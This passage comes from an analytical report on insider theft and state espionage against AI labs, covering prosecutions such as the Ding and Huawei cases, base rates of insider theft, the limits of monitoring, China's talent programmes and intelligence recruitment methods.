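The largest company convicted in a recent trade-secret case is Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. On November 24, 2026, an American jury convicted it of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026). Huawei is one of the world's biggest suppliers of wireless network equipment and has the engineers and factories to turn a stolen design into products, whereas Zhisuan had two full-time employees besides its founder.

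The table separates three possible purposes of a theft, which news coverage often runs together.

| Case | Direction by a state | Private gain | Move to a rival | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | OpenAI believed there was none | Unknown | None known | No public account of who did it |
| Ding, Google | Not proved; the judge acquitted him of espionage | Proved; he meant to benefit himself and his start-up | He was setting up his own company in China | Seven theft convictions, under appeal |
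| Li, xAI | Not alleged in xAI's suit | Alleged | Alleged; he had accepted a job at OpenAI | Civil suit; temporary order in September 2025 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Prosecutors cite Saudi ties but have not charged it | Not charged | None alleged | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |
| Huawei | Not needed for the verdict | Commercial gain for the company | Huawei was itself a competitor | Convicted in November 2026 |

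None of these cases contains proof that a government directed a theft from an AI lab. Such proof is hard to get even when prosecutors are convinced it exists. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes an economic espionage prosecution of foreign state-owned companies that the Justice Department eventually dropped for good. The government had won the preliminary arguments about whether it could prosecute the companies, but it still had to prove at trial what had happened in more than one country many years earlier.

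None of the cases involves the theft of a frontier model's weights either. Ding took documents about hardware and software, the 2023 hacker took details from discussions, and prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held recordings. Other incidents at AI companies have involved source code or unauthorised use of a model. The known cases fit Aschenbrenner's view that a lab's methods are more exposed than its weights, but five cases are too few to establish it.

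### What the cases suggest about clustering

The Ding case shows that having only a few companies provides little protection if each one shares its secrets widely internally. Grimes's lowest estimate for large conspiracies was about 4 leaks per million people per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 160,000 people leaks a secret in a given year is about 47%. In this respect, Google alone was as exposed as a whole industry of smaller organizations. Most of those people would have had no use for a document about connecting TPUs.

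Google also rents its TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so the secrets Ding copied concerned machines on which more than one lab relied.

Google's resources did little to prevent Ding's theft, but they made it possible to prove. Once Google had the tip, its logs let investigators reconstruct 19 months of his activity, down to the day he made each upload. The logs also showed that he tried to delete thousands of files from his work laptop on his last morning with it.

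The locations of these cases don't show whether clustering raises the risk of theft. Google, OpenAI and xAI all have offices in the Bay Area, and OpenAI appears in three of the four AI cases, twice as the victim and once as the new employer. But most of the frontier labs are in the Bay Area, so most thefts from frontier labs would happen there even if clustering had no effect on the risk. Measuring the effect would require comparing thefts per employee at these labs with the rate at equally valuable companies that are more spread out. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI.

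### The thefts that never become cases

A theft becomes a public case only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it, and both steps make some kinds of thief more likely to appear in the public record than others. Google's security team had already closed its file on Ding and reopened it after a tip from a stranger, which came because Ding had promoted himself on stage. An intelligence service is unlikely to draw attention to itself that way, so Ding is a poor guide to the typical thief.

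Whether a victim discloses a theft depends on what it can gain by doing so. An employer that sues a former engineer may win a court order that keeps its secrets from a rival, and its complaint becomes public when it sues. A lab that suspects a foreign intelligence service has no one it can usefully sue, and an announcement might alarm customers or reveal to the spies what the lab knows. OpenAI kept the forum hack private for more than a year, until reporters found out.

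An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose employees commit 50 thefts for private gain and foreign states commit another 50. Victims notice 40% of the employees' thefts and disclose half of those, so ten become public. They notice 10% of the states' thefts and disclose a fifth of those, so one becomes public. More than 90% of the public cases would then involve private gain, although states committed half of the thefts.

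Investigators' priorities also distort the record. During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department's China Initiative brought a series of prosecutions against American academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. If the FBI looks harder at one group of researchers, it will find more of that group's offences and miss more of everyone else's. The nationalities of a few defendants are therefore poor evidence about which employees are most likely to steal.

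The lack of any confirmed theft of frontier weights has the same weakness. If each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that three thefts all stayed hidden and an 11% chance that ten did. The lack of confirmed thefts would then be good evidence against frequent thefts but almost no evidence against a few. If the chance of exposure were one in twenty, even ten thefts would all stay hidden 60% of the time.

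Theft of insights is even less likely to become public, because a researcher who explains a training method over dinner leaves no record of a transfer.

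## How often do insiders steal, why, and can they be caught?

Nobody has measured the base rate of insider theft, meaning the share of all employees who steal secrets, at AI labs or at companies in general. Researchers have mostly studied people whom employers or the police caught. Their studies are a fair guide to why and when insiders steal, but they don't reliably show how many do.

### Counting the people who get caught

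The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two crimes in the Ding case, trade secret theft and economic espionage. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, found 190 cases under the Act, with 276 defendants, in federal court records from 1996 to 2020, or about eight cases a year nationwide.

Turning a count like this into a rate requires dividing it by the number of people who could have committed the crime. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021), of the libertarian Cato Institute, used the whole population. He counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, or about one spy a year for every 13.1 million native-born Americans and one for every 2.2 million foreign-born residents. Companies were the victims in only 16.3% of the cases, and many of the people counted had broken weapons-export laws.

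At the foreign-born rate, a lab with 5,000 employees, all of them born abroad, would have one identified spy every 440 years. That figure is a poor guide for labs because its denominator includes children, pensioners and millions of workers with nothing worth stealing. A better denominator is the 20,900 researchers and engineers whom Zeki counted at ten AI companies. The three named cases since 2022 are Ding, who was convicted of theft, and Li and Alfozan, who stand accused. The workforce was smaller for most of that time, so the rate is very roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and two of them may not end in conviction.

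The true rate could be many times higher, because companies privately handle most of the thefts they notice. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which organizations said they had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without going to court or the police. The survey is old and covered sabotage and fraud as well as theft, but the reasons for keeping quiet haven't changed much. The survey also leaves out thefts that employers never noticed.

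Civil lawsuits are another way to gauge the gap. Companies filed more than 1,500 trade-secret suits in federal district courts in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*, nearly 200 times the yearly average of criminal cases in Kim's data. Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026) reported that the number in California rose from 120 to 208 in a year. Charles River Associates' *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025) counted 36 suits that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first half of 2025, up from 20 a year earlier. But a lawsuit is only an allegation, some suits concern a business partner rather than an employee, and the total also rises when companies become more willing to sue.

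Surveys of firms are no substitute for knowing what share of employees steal. INSA (2021), an American association for the intelligence industry, cites a finding that insiders were known or suspected to have committed about 23% of electronic crimes. It also cites a 2015 survey in which 45% of respondents thought insiders were a greater risk than outsiders. The first figure is a share of crimes, not of employees, and the second is an opinion. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software deserve extra caution because alarming results help sell it.

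Two research programmes have studied individual offenders in more detail. Since 2001, CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected records of hundreds of insider crimes. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyses 48 thefts from this collection that led to prosecution. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies whom to trust with secrets, keeps a database of American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people, most of whom took government secrets, not commercial ones.

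Kao and Tadepalli (2025) searched more broadly in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, combining court filings with news reports and security firms' announcements, and including hacking as well as insider theft.

| Source | Sample | Period | Denominator | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 276 defendants | 1996–2020 | None | Thieves whom prosecutors didn't charge under the Act |
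| Nowrasteh | 1,485 identified spies | 1990–2019 | US population | Spies nobody identified; hackers abroad |
| Kao and Tadepalli | 164 attempts against companies | 1995–2024 | None | Attempts nobody detected or made public |
| Moore and colleagues | 48 insider thefts | Published in 2011 | None | Thefts that never reached an American court |
| Herbig | 209 American citizens | 1947–2015 | None | Foreign nationals; spies nobody discovered |

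In more than half of the cases where Kao and Tadepalli could rank the victim by size, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrowly defined industry. This fits the argument that spies concentrate on a few leading companies, but large companies may also be better at noticing theft, and prosecutors may prefer cases with famous victims. The pattern disappeared when the two economists defined industries more broadly.

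The choice of cases also affects who appears to be behind the thefts. Kao and Tadepalli attribute 79% of their cases to China. In Kim's sample, prosecutors accused 46% of defendants of stealing for someone in China and 42% of stealing for someone in the United States.

Prosecutors may not treat all suspects alike either. Kim found that 26% of defendants with Asian names were never convicted or pleaded guilty only to offences such as false statements, against 11% of those with Western names. Kim concludes that prosecutors were more than twice as likely to accuse Asian defendants falsely, but the data don't establish this, because a failed prosecution doesn't prove innocence. In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) tested for prejudice in similar cases up to June 2021. According to a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, their evidence suggests that prejudice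 may have tainted prosecutors' decisions. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, rejects the methods of an earlier study by Kim and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, matters in China-related cases. A lab that used these prosecutions to decide which employees to watch would copy any bias in them.

### The colleague who leaves and the colleague who recruits

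Moore and colleagues sorted their 48 cases into two patterns. In 27 of them the thief was an "Entitled Independent", their term for someone who acted mostly alone and took information to a new job or a side business. Three-quarters stole material from their own area of work, 37% had helped to create it, and many seem to have felt that it was theirs. In 41% of the cases the employee had signed an agreement that it belonged to the company, yet fewer than a quarter of these thieves explicitly tried to deceive their employer. More than a third had no particular plan for what they took and wanted it in case it became useful.

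The other 21 cases involved an "Ambitious Leader", an employee or outsider who recruited insiders for a larger purpose, such as building a competing product. In 71% of these cases, planning began more than a month before the insider left, compared with 33% for the Entitled Independents, and deception was about twice as common. In just over half of the cases, the lead insider had access to only part of the material and had to get the rest, usually by bringing in colleagues.

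That finding gives another reason for compartmentalization, besides limiting how much one person can take. A thief who needs three compartments has to ask for unusual access or persuade someone else to help, and either step might alert the employer. The CERT researchers found warning signs in the behaviour or computer use of every Ambitious Leader case, but they already knew how each case ended. A manager who sees the same signs at the time doesn't know that.

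Across both groups, 56% of the insiders stole something within a month of resigning. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) examines how far back an employer should look when someone leaves. Only 26 of 93 thefts in the CERT database had suitable facts and exact dates. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of days between each person's last known theft and departure, and used it to simulate further cases. About 70% of last thefts fell within the final 60 days of employment, and slightly more than 30% within the final three weeks.

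They take this to mean that a two-month review can catch about 70% of such thieves, which assumes that the reviewer recognises every theft in the logs. They also acknowledge that the curve fitted the 26 cases badly by the usual statistical test. A more serious limitation for AI labs is that the researchers selected only people who had left before anyone discovered the theft, so the 60-day figure can't be applied to a spy who stays for years and passes on secrets throughout.

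*Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 cases from the CERT database in which insiders stole for foreign beneficiaries. Nearly all of the thieves wanted to give a competitor a business advantage or start a company. More than 70% were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for American organizations. The foreign organization at least knew what the insider was doing in 18 cases, but it clearly made the first approach in only six.

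In 22 of the 29 cases, the thief stole for an organization or government in their country of birth. We can't calculate from this what share of engineers born in those countries steal, because the cases don't show how many such engineers there are. If there were 100,000, for example, the 22 thieves would be 0.022% of them.

### Motives, and what high pay might do to them

Herbig's database has the best figures on motive, although the coders had to infer motives from press reports, books and court documents. Many of the 209 spies had more than one motive. Herbig reports each motive as a share of all motives recorded in a period. The table uses the same counts to show the share of spies who had each motive, so its columns add up to more than 100%.

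| Motive | Began spying 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Grievance | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Wish to help or please someone | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition or ego | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money is still the most common motive for spying, but it has become less dominant. It was the sole or main motive for 37% of spies in the most recent group, and about as many acted solely or mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. This loyalty category includes ideology, such as support for communism or a terrorist group. It has grown partly because the definition of spying is broader, since the later cases include more leakers and people who broke export laws.

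Spying also paid badly. Of the people who began after 1990, 68% received nothing. They may still have wanted money, since about half of the unpaid spies across all three periods were caught before they could deliver anything.

Insiders often have more than one motive. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst in Herbig's study, accepted cash, restaurant meals and gambling trips to Las Vegas from a businessman who was secretly working for China. Bergersen also considered the man a friend and hoped for a well-paid consulting job after leaving the government.

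None of these studies covers frontier labs, where some researchers hold shares worth millions of dollars, so the effect of such pay on each motive must be inferred. It should make small bribes less tempting. In the study by Collins and colleagues, one senior engineer received just over $150,000 over more than five years for selling a manufacturer's secrets, which were worth an estimated $45 million or more. A rich AI researcher would have little reason to risk prison for that sum, though a state that badly wanted a secret could offer far more. Contractors and support staff may have valuable access without the high pay.

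Shares can also discourage theft. An employee who is fired may lose unvested shares, and a leak that helps a competitor could reduce the value of the rest. Both restraints weaken once someone has sold their shares, as xAI alleges Li had done before copying its files.

Grievances could get worse as pay rises. In a third of the Entitled Independent cases, the thief had shown dissatisfaction, often after the employer refused a raise, a promotion or a transfer. At a lab whose value has multiplied, someone who joined a year late may do the same work as a colleague whose shares have made them rich. The later hire may resent earning a tenth as much, even on a large salary.

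Conditions at AI labs probably strengthen the ambition to found a company more than any other motive for theft. Many of the suspects in Kao and Tadepalli's cases intended to start their own firms. An AI researcher with savings and eager investors can do this more easily than most engineers, and may believe that a method they invented belongs to them. Among CERT's Ambitious Leader cases, 62% of the insiders had helped to develop what they stole. Most founders of spinout labs presumably take only their skills, but a secret is hard to distinguish from a skill when the secret is an idea.

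Pay probably matters least to people who act out of loyalty or conviction. Someone who wants to help their home country, or who believes a lab's research should be public, may not want payment. A large salary also doesn't protect relatives abroad from threats. Coercion is rare in Herbig's data, but they cover only American citizens, and people who spy under threat may be less likely to be discovered.

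### How employers look for theft

Insiders seldom need to break in. In the cases Collins and colleagues studied, no insider whose method was known used malicious software or exploited a technical flaw. Of the 21 insiders whose access level was recorded, 17 had authorised accounts, although six of those 17 had no permission to see what they stole. Security software designed to stop outsiders is therefore of limited help, and employers have to look for suspicious use of legitimate access.

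Security teams start with access logs, which record the account that opened each file and the time. Software can compare each person's activity with their own past behaviour or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. This comparison will flag an engineer who normally opens 30 documents a week and suddenly opens 3,000, but it may miss one who copies 30 a week for two years.

Transfer limits restrict how much data can leave a company, and by what route. In the 50 thefts that Hanley and colleagues examined, the most common routes were work email and removable drives, at 30% of cases each, and remote access to the network, at 28%. A company can block some of these routes, cap the size of transfers through others, or require a second person to approve large transfers. Such limits work best for very large files, such as model weights. In a presentation, CERT recommends that companies inspect both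 outgoing and incoming data, and that they check technical alerts against concerns the personnel department already knows about.

Colleagues and outsiders can report things that no log contains. A colleague may know, for example, that someone has lied about a new job or keeps asking about a project they don't work on. In Herbig's study, surveillance and tips together made up roughly three-fifths of the known methods of detection, though investigators often conceal how they caught a spy. Google also learned of Ding's Beijing presentation from a tip. But people report what they notice only if they know whom to tell and trust the employer to be fair.

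A departure review brings these sources together when someone resigns. In the procedure that Moore, McIntire and colleagues describe, the personnel department tells the technical staff that an employee with access to valuable secrets is leaving. The technical staff then examine that person's activity over about the previous two months and keep monitoring it until the last day. They report anything suspicious to the people responsible for the data, who know whether the person's work required it. The company can then raise the matter at the exit interview. The review is possible only if the company keeps its logs for at least as long as the period it examines.

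Catching a thief before the information reaches its buyer seems to greatly reduce the harm to the company. Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue and research spending at successfully targeted companies fell by roughly 40% within five years, relative to others in the same industry. They found no such effect in the 38 cases where the attempt failed. But in 77% of all the cases they collected, the information had already been delivered. Hanley and colleagues warn that many of the signs they list would appear only during or after a theft.

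### Fifty false alarms

Even an accurate monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people if thieves are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom steal secrets during a year. By the end of the year, its software has flagged 90% of the thieves and only 1% of everyone else. It will have flagged four or five thieves (90% of 5 is 4.5) and about 50 innocent people (1% of 4,995). The share of flagged people who are guilty is

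4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.95) ≈ 8%

Innocent employees outnumber thieves by 999 to 1, so even if most thieves trigger alerts, a small error rate among the innocent produces more. An alert still raises the chance that a given employee is a thief from 0.1% to about 8%. That justifies a discreet look at the logs, but not firing or accusing the employee.

The lab can do much better by combining signals. Suppose a second check is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the lab investigates only people flagged by both, it will investigate, on average, about four of the five thieves (90% of 90% is 81%) and half an innocent person. About 89% of its suspects will be guilty, but it will miss about one thief in five instead of one in ten.

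| Thieves among 5,000 staff | Share of suspects who are guilty, one signal | Share who are guilty, two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 62% |
| 5 | 8% | 89% |
| 50 | 48% | 99% |

The results depend heavily on the base rate of theft, which nobody knows. Five thieves a year among 5,000 people is an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000, about 20 times the rough rate from the three named cases. The assumed rate would be right if one theft in twenty became public.

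Independent signals are also hard to find. An engineer preparing a large training run may download a lot of data, work at night and log in from home, all for the same innocent reason. If 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first check also set off the second, 15 of them would remain suspects alongside the four thieves, so only 21% of the suspects would be guilty. A second alert from the same logs may add little. A colleague's report is more useful because it comes from a different source, unless the first alert prompted it.

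Resignation is another useful signal. If 750 of the 5,000 employees leave in a year, including four of the five thieves, checking only the leavers would flag three or four thieves and seven or eight innocent people. About a third of the alerts would be right, instead of 8%. But the lab would miss the thief who stayed, who might be the one working for a foreign intelligence service.

The example favors the software by assuming it can wrongly flag each person at most once a year. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent staff every week, it would produce about 2,600 false alerts a year. Investigators who find nothing in hundreds of alerts in a row are likely to start closing them too quickly.

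Limiting access helps here too. If only 60 people can open the files containing a lab's best training recipe, a 1% error rate produces less than one false alarm a year, and a security team could look carefully at every unusual event, which it could not do for 5,000 people.

### Theft that leaves no file

All of these methods work best when something is copied. CERT counts a case as theft of intellectual property only if the insider used information technology to take it, so a researcher who memorised a method and explained it to a competitor wouldn't appear in its data. The 60-day window and the common routes of theft are findings about files, and nobody has comparable figures for insights that people carry in their heads.

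A log may record that a researcher opened a document, but if the job required it, the entry looks like every other entry that week. When a researcher leaves, a review can establish that they copied nothing, but not what they remember.

The victim may learn of such a leak only from someone who worked for the recipient. The manufacturer whose engineer sold secrets for more than five years found out when it interviewed a job candidate who had worked for the buyer. AI researchers often move between labs, which spreads secrets but could also expose leaks in this way, since a new hire may know where a competitor got its ideas. This would help less against a foreign intelligence service, because its staff rarely apply for jobs at the companies they spy on.

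## How do states recruit researchers and put pressure on their families?

Most governments that want foreign researchers' knowledge try to hire them openly. They usually do this through talent programmes, which offer money, posts or research funding to people from abroad. Many countries have such programmes, and taking part is usually legal. But intelligence services also use job offers and paid talks as cover, and a researcher invited by a foreign university may not be able to tell who is behind the invitation.

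### How a talent programme works

A recruitment programme starts with a search for candidates. According to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), China's education ministry told local governments to list the skills they lacked. The ministry also expected education counsellors at Chinese embassies and consulates to record the Chinese-born experts in their area, find out who was "inclined to return" and make plans to bring them home.

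The state then makes the researcher an offer. Under the Thousand Talents Plan, which China launched in 2008, a full-time recruit could get 3.5 million yuan (about $489,000) to start a laboratory, at least 1 million yuan to settle in, and 400,000 yuan a year in extra salary. Part-time recruits could get 500,000 yuan for research and 30,000 yuan (about $4,000) for each month they spent in China.

China had expected full-time posts to attract enough people, but many preferred to keep their jobs abroad. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 participants, 73.5% were part-time, and the short-term version of the plan let people come for only two or three months a year. Part-time posts worried the American government much more than full-time ones. Unlike someone who moves to China, a researcher who commutes can bring new knowledge from abroad every year, and may set up a Chinese laboratory that mirrors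 their American one. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) notes that the branch for younger scientists, Young Thousand Talents, caused less concern because it required them to work in China full-time.

Recruitment contracts set out what researchers must do in return. Prosecutors said that the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had a three-year Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology, worth up to $50,000 a month plus more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. His duties included training young researchers, applying for patents and publishing in the Wuhan university's name. Prosecutors didn't charge him with theft, but in December 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about his links to Thousand Talents.

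Taking a foreign post can be lawful or criminal, depending on what the recruit does. Suppose a Chinese university offers a summer job to an engineer at a frontier lab. If the lab agrees and the engineer teaches only published methods, the arrangement is normally lawful. If the engineer hides the job from the lab, they have probably broken their employment contract, and lying about it to a federal agency would be a crime. Handing over the lab's unpublished training methods would be theft, regardless of how the work is described in the contract. Linwei Ding applied to a Shanghai talent programme only after he had copied Google's files, so the programme seems more like a reward he hoped for than the reason he copied them.

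A 2022 American law, published on the government website govinfo, sets two conditions for calling a talent programme "malign". The sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an entity based in one, or an institution or programme on an official list. The programme must also reward the recruit for at least one of nine things, such as transferring an American organization's information without permission, recruiting other researchers, hiding the post from an employer, or accepting a contract that the recruit can hardly ever leave.

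Researchers on federally funded projects must certify every year that they don't belong to such a programme, according to the University of California Office of the President's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs (MFTRP)*. The requirement doesn't cover engineers at private labs without federal research awards, so it applies mainly to university scientists, who publish much of what they know. Frontier labs have to write and enforce their own rules about second jobs.

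### What China has gained from its programmes

By 2018 China's Thousand Talents Plan had 7,000 to 8,000 participants, according to the National Academies. In 2019 six national ministries or agencies were running 13 talent programmes, and local governments had started at least 183 more. After American officials began investigating participants, China merged five parts of the plan into a scheme with a blander name. Programmes have changed names so often that the US Defense Department stopped updating its lists of them.

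After reviewing more than 500 government documents, Reuters found in 2023 that China had revived the plan (The Japan Times, 2023). Three sources told Reuters that typical signing bonuses were 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The industry ministry oversees the main replacement, Qiming, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. China has also created a visa for young scientists who don't yet have an employer there (Times Higher Education, *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists*). Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in which the city of Beijing would recruit 1,000 top scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in fields including AI. Strider sells intelligence about this kind of risk, so it has an interest in the subject.

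The best evidence on the results of recruitment comes from a study in the journal *Science* of the first four groups of Young Thousand Talents recruits. It compared 339 scientists who returned to China with scientists abroad who had Chinese surnames. The recruits had ranked in roughly the top 10% to 15% for productivity before they moved, and afterwards they were 27% more productive than those who stayed overseas, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. The study attributes this gain to bigger budgets and larger teams. The programme cost less than 0.5% of China's academic research budget.

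But Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* reports that the programme was not yet attracting the very best people. The researchers also surveyed 73 scientists who had turned the offer down and stayed abroad. This evidence all concerns academic scientists recruited from 2011 onwards, and their publication output doesn't show how much an AI engineer's unpublished knowledge would be worth to a Chinese company.

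Very few of the recruits were foreigners. The same is true in AI. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. China has still succeeded in attracting Chinese researchers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Carnegie China study which found that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, and *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number who are going home.

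It is hard to say how much of this the programmes achieved. RIETI's *China in Transition* lists other attractions, including social status, cultural identity and the chance to take part in the country's development. DeepSeek's success also showed that a Chinese researcher could do frontier work without leaving China. A researcher who resigns from an American lab and moves to Hangzhou for any of these reasons takes a good deal of knowledge with them, and may have committed no crime if they copied nothing.

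Other governments recruit in similar ways. Russia's "megagrants", which began in 2010, paid leading scientists from abroad to set up laboratories at Russian universities and spend at least four months a year there. In 2025 the European Union announced €500 million to attract researchers, and Canada announced a C$1.7 billion plan. A researcher with a part-time post in Toronto could also reveal a lab's methods to a competitor, but Canada is not a country of concern under American law, and nobody has accused its programme of being a cover for spying.

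### From a paid talk to a list of files

Yanjun Xu was a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. His trial in Cincinnati produced one of the most detailed public accounts of how such an agency recruits technical experts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes the steps.

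From at least December 2013, Xu used false names, front companies and universities to approach people at leading aviation firms. He often invited them to China to give a talk, and paid their travel costs and a fee. While MSS officers took the guests to dinner, Xu and his colleagues tried to hack the computers in the guests' hotel rooms or copy their data.

In March 2017 a GE Aviation employee in Cincinnati was invited to speak at a Chinese university. The employee went that May, met Xu, and accepted a fee and payment of expenses. The FBI then took over the correspondence, posing as the employee. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about system specifications and the design process. With GE's cooperation, the FBI sent him a two-page document marked with a warning about proprietary information. The following month he asked for a copy of the file directory on the employee's work computer.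 The directory would have given him only file names, but he could have used them to decide which files to request next.

Xu also suggested a meeting in Europe. On April 1 he travelled to Belgium with cash and photographs of the employee, and police arrested him there. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of attempted economic espionage, attempted trade secret theft and two counts of conspiracy. Flying's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage* reported that prosecutors didn't charge the GE employee.

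The FBI was writing the replies for most of the ten months between the invitation and the first sensitive request, so that interval is not a reliable guide to how fast such approaches move. Xu knew to approach GE's staff because he wanted its composite fan module, an aircraft engine part that no other company had been able to duplicate. Staff at a frontier lab are exposed in the same way if the lab has a method that no rival has.

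Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, helped Xu choose whom to recruit. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people in America, and Ji sent back background reports on them. In September 2022, a jury convicted Ji of working for the MSS.

Saudi Arabia, like China, has recruited from the technology industry. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. An aide to the Saudi crown prince had given him a luxury watch and later sent him large sums of money, and Abouammo looked up private account details of the kingdom's critics. The Saudis wanted information about people rather than technology, but they got it by befriending an employee who already had access.

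Much of the early contact now happens online. On June 3, 2026, the security services of the "Five Eyes" alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned that Chinese military intelligence was recruiting through job sites. According to the UK Defence Journal, officers pose as consultants or recruiters from plausible-looking companies outside China and advertise for policy and defence analysts. They rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information, interview them online, and ask for a trial report on a general subject such as trade.

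After the first report, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Each report earns from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, with more for sensitive material. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) warns that people have often shared too much by the time they realise who is paying. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) reports that Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims as fabrication and slander.

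The bulletin lists soldiers, officials, academics and journalists among the people most at risk, but not staff at AI companies. The method would need few changes to work on AI company staff. Investors and consultants routinely pay engineers to explain their industry, so a request for a short paper on trends in model training would look ordinary. The recruiter could later threaten to reveal even a small first payment.

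Some researchers may never learn that they helped a foreign intelligence service. *China AI Espionage* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that in September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said a China-linked institution had funded academic research on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and secretly passed the results to Chinese intelligence. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers might have contributed unwittingly. This is one of the few official accounts directly about AI researchers, but it concerns universities, where much of the work would probably have become public anyway.

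### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang, who led the chip company Nvidia, admitted in 2026 that he had been unfaithful to his wife. In October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, a Chinese business executive, to collect information on him. The ministry allegedly wanted to learn about American AI chips, and may also have hoped that Nvidia would lobby for China to get more advanced American technology. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) gives a timeline of newspaper reports up to November 9.

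These reports rest on unnamed officials, and the agencies have not published their evidence. According to the Times, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's board that he had been intimate with an executive whom American intelligence believed to be working for China, but he has not publicly said who the affair was with. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Alice Huang. According to The Korea Daily, CNN reported that American agencies disagree about whether she was a formal operative or a private citizen whom the state had co-opted.

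A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the report as "groundless speculation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, and the company opened an independent investigation. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

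No public evidence shows that he knew of her alleged role or knowingly acted for China. His lobbying for chip sales to China isn't good evidence of influence, because he had argued for them for years and Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from them. Alice Huang had business reasons to know him, since she had helped to run Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company whose Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

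American government agencies were monitoring Alice Huang's communications when they came across the relationship, the Times reported. Officials didn't at that time give Jensen Huang a "defensive briefing", which warns someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. A warning might have exposed the surveillance or disturbed a separate investigation into Megaspeed. Agencies that discover an approach to an AI researcher would face the same choice, and they could again decide to keep monitoring without warning the researcher.

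### Pressure through relatives

A state can also threaten a researcher's family. People often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law in debates about Chinese researchers abroad. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 10 lets intelligence agencies operate abroad, and Article 14 lets them ask citizens for help. On a plain reading, a Chinese citizen at a San Francisco lab would have to help the Ministry of State Security if it asked.

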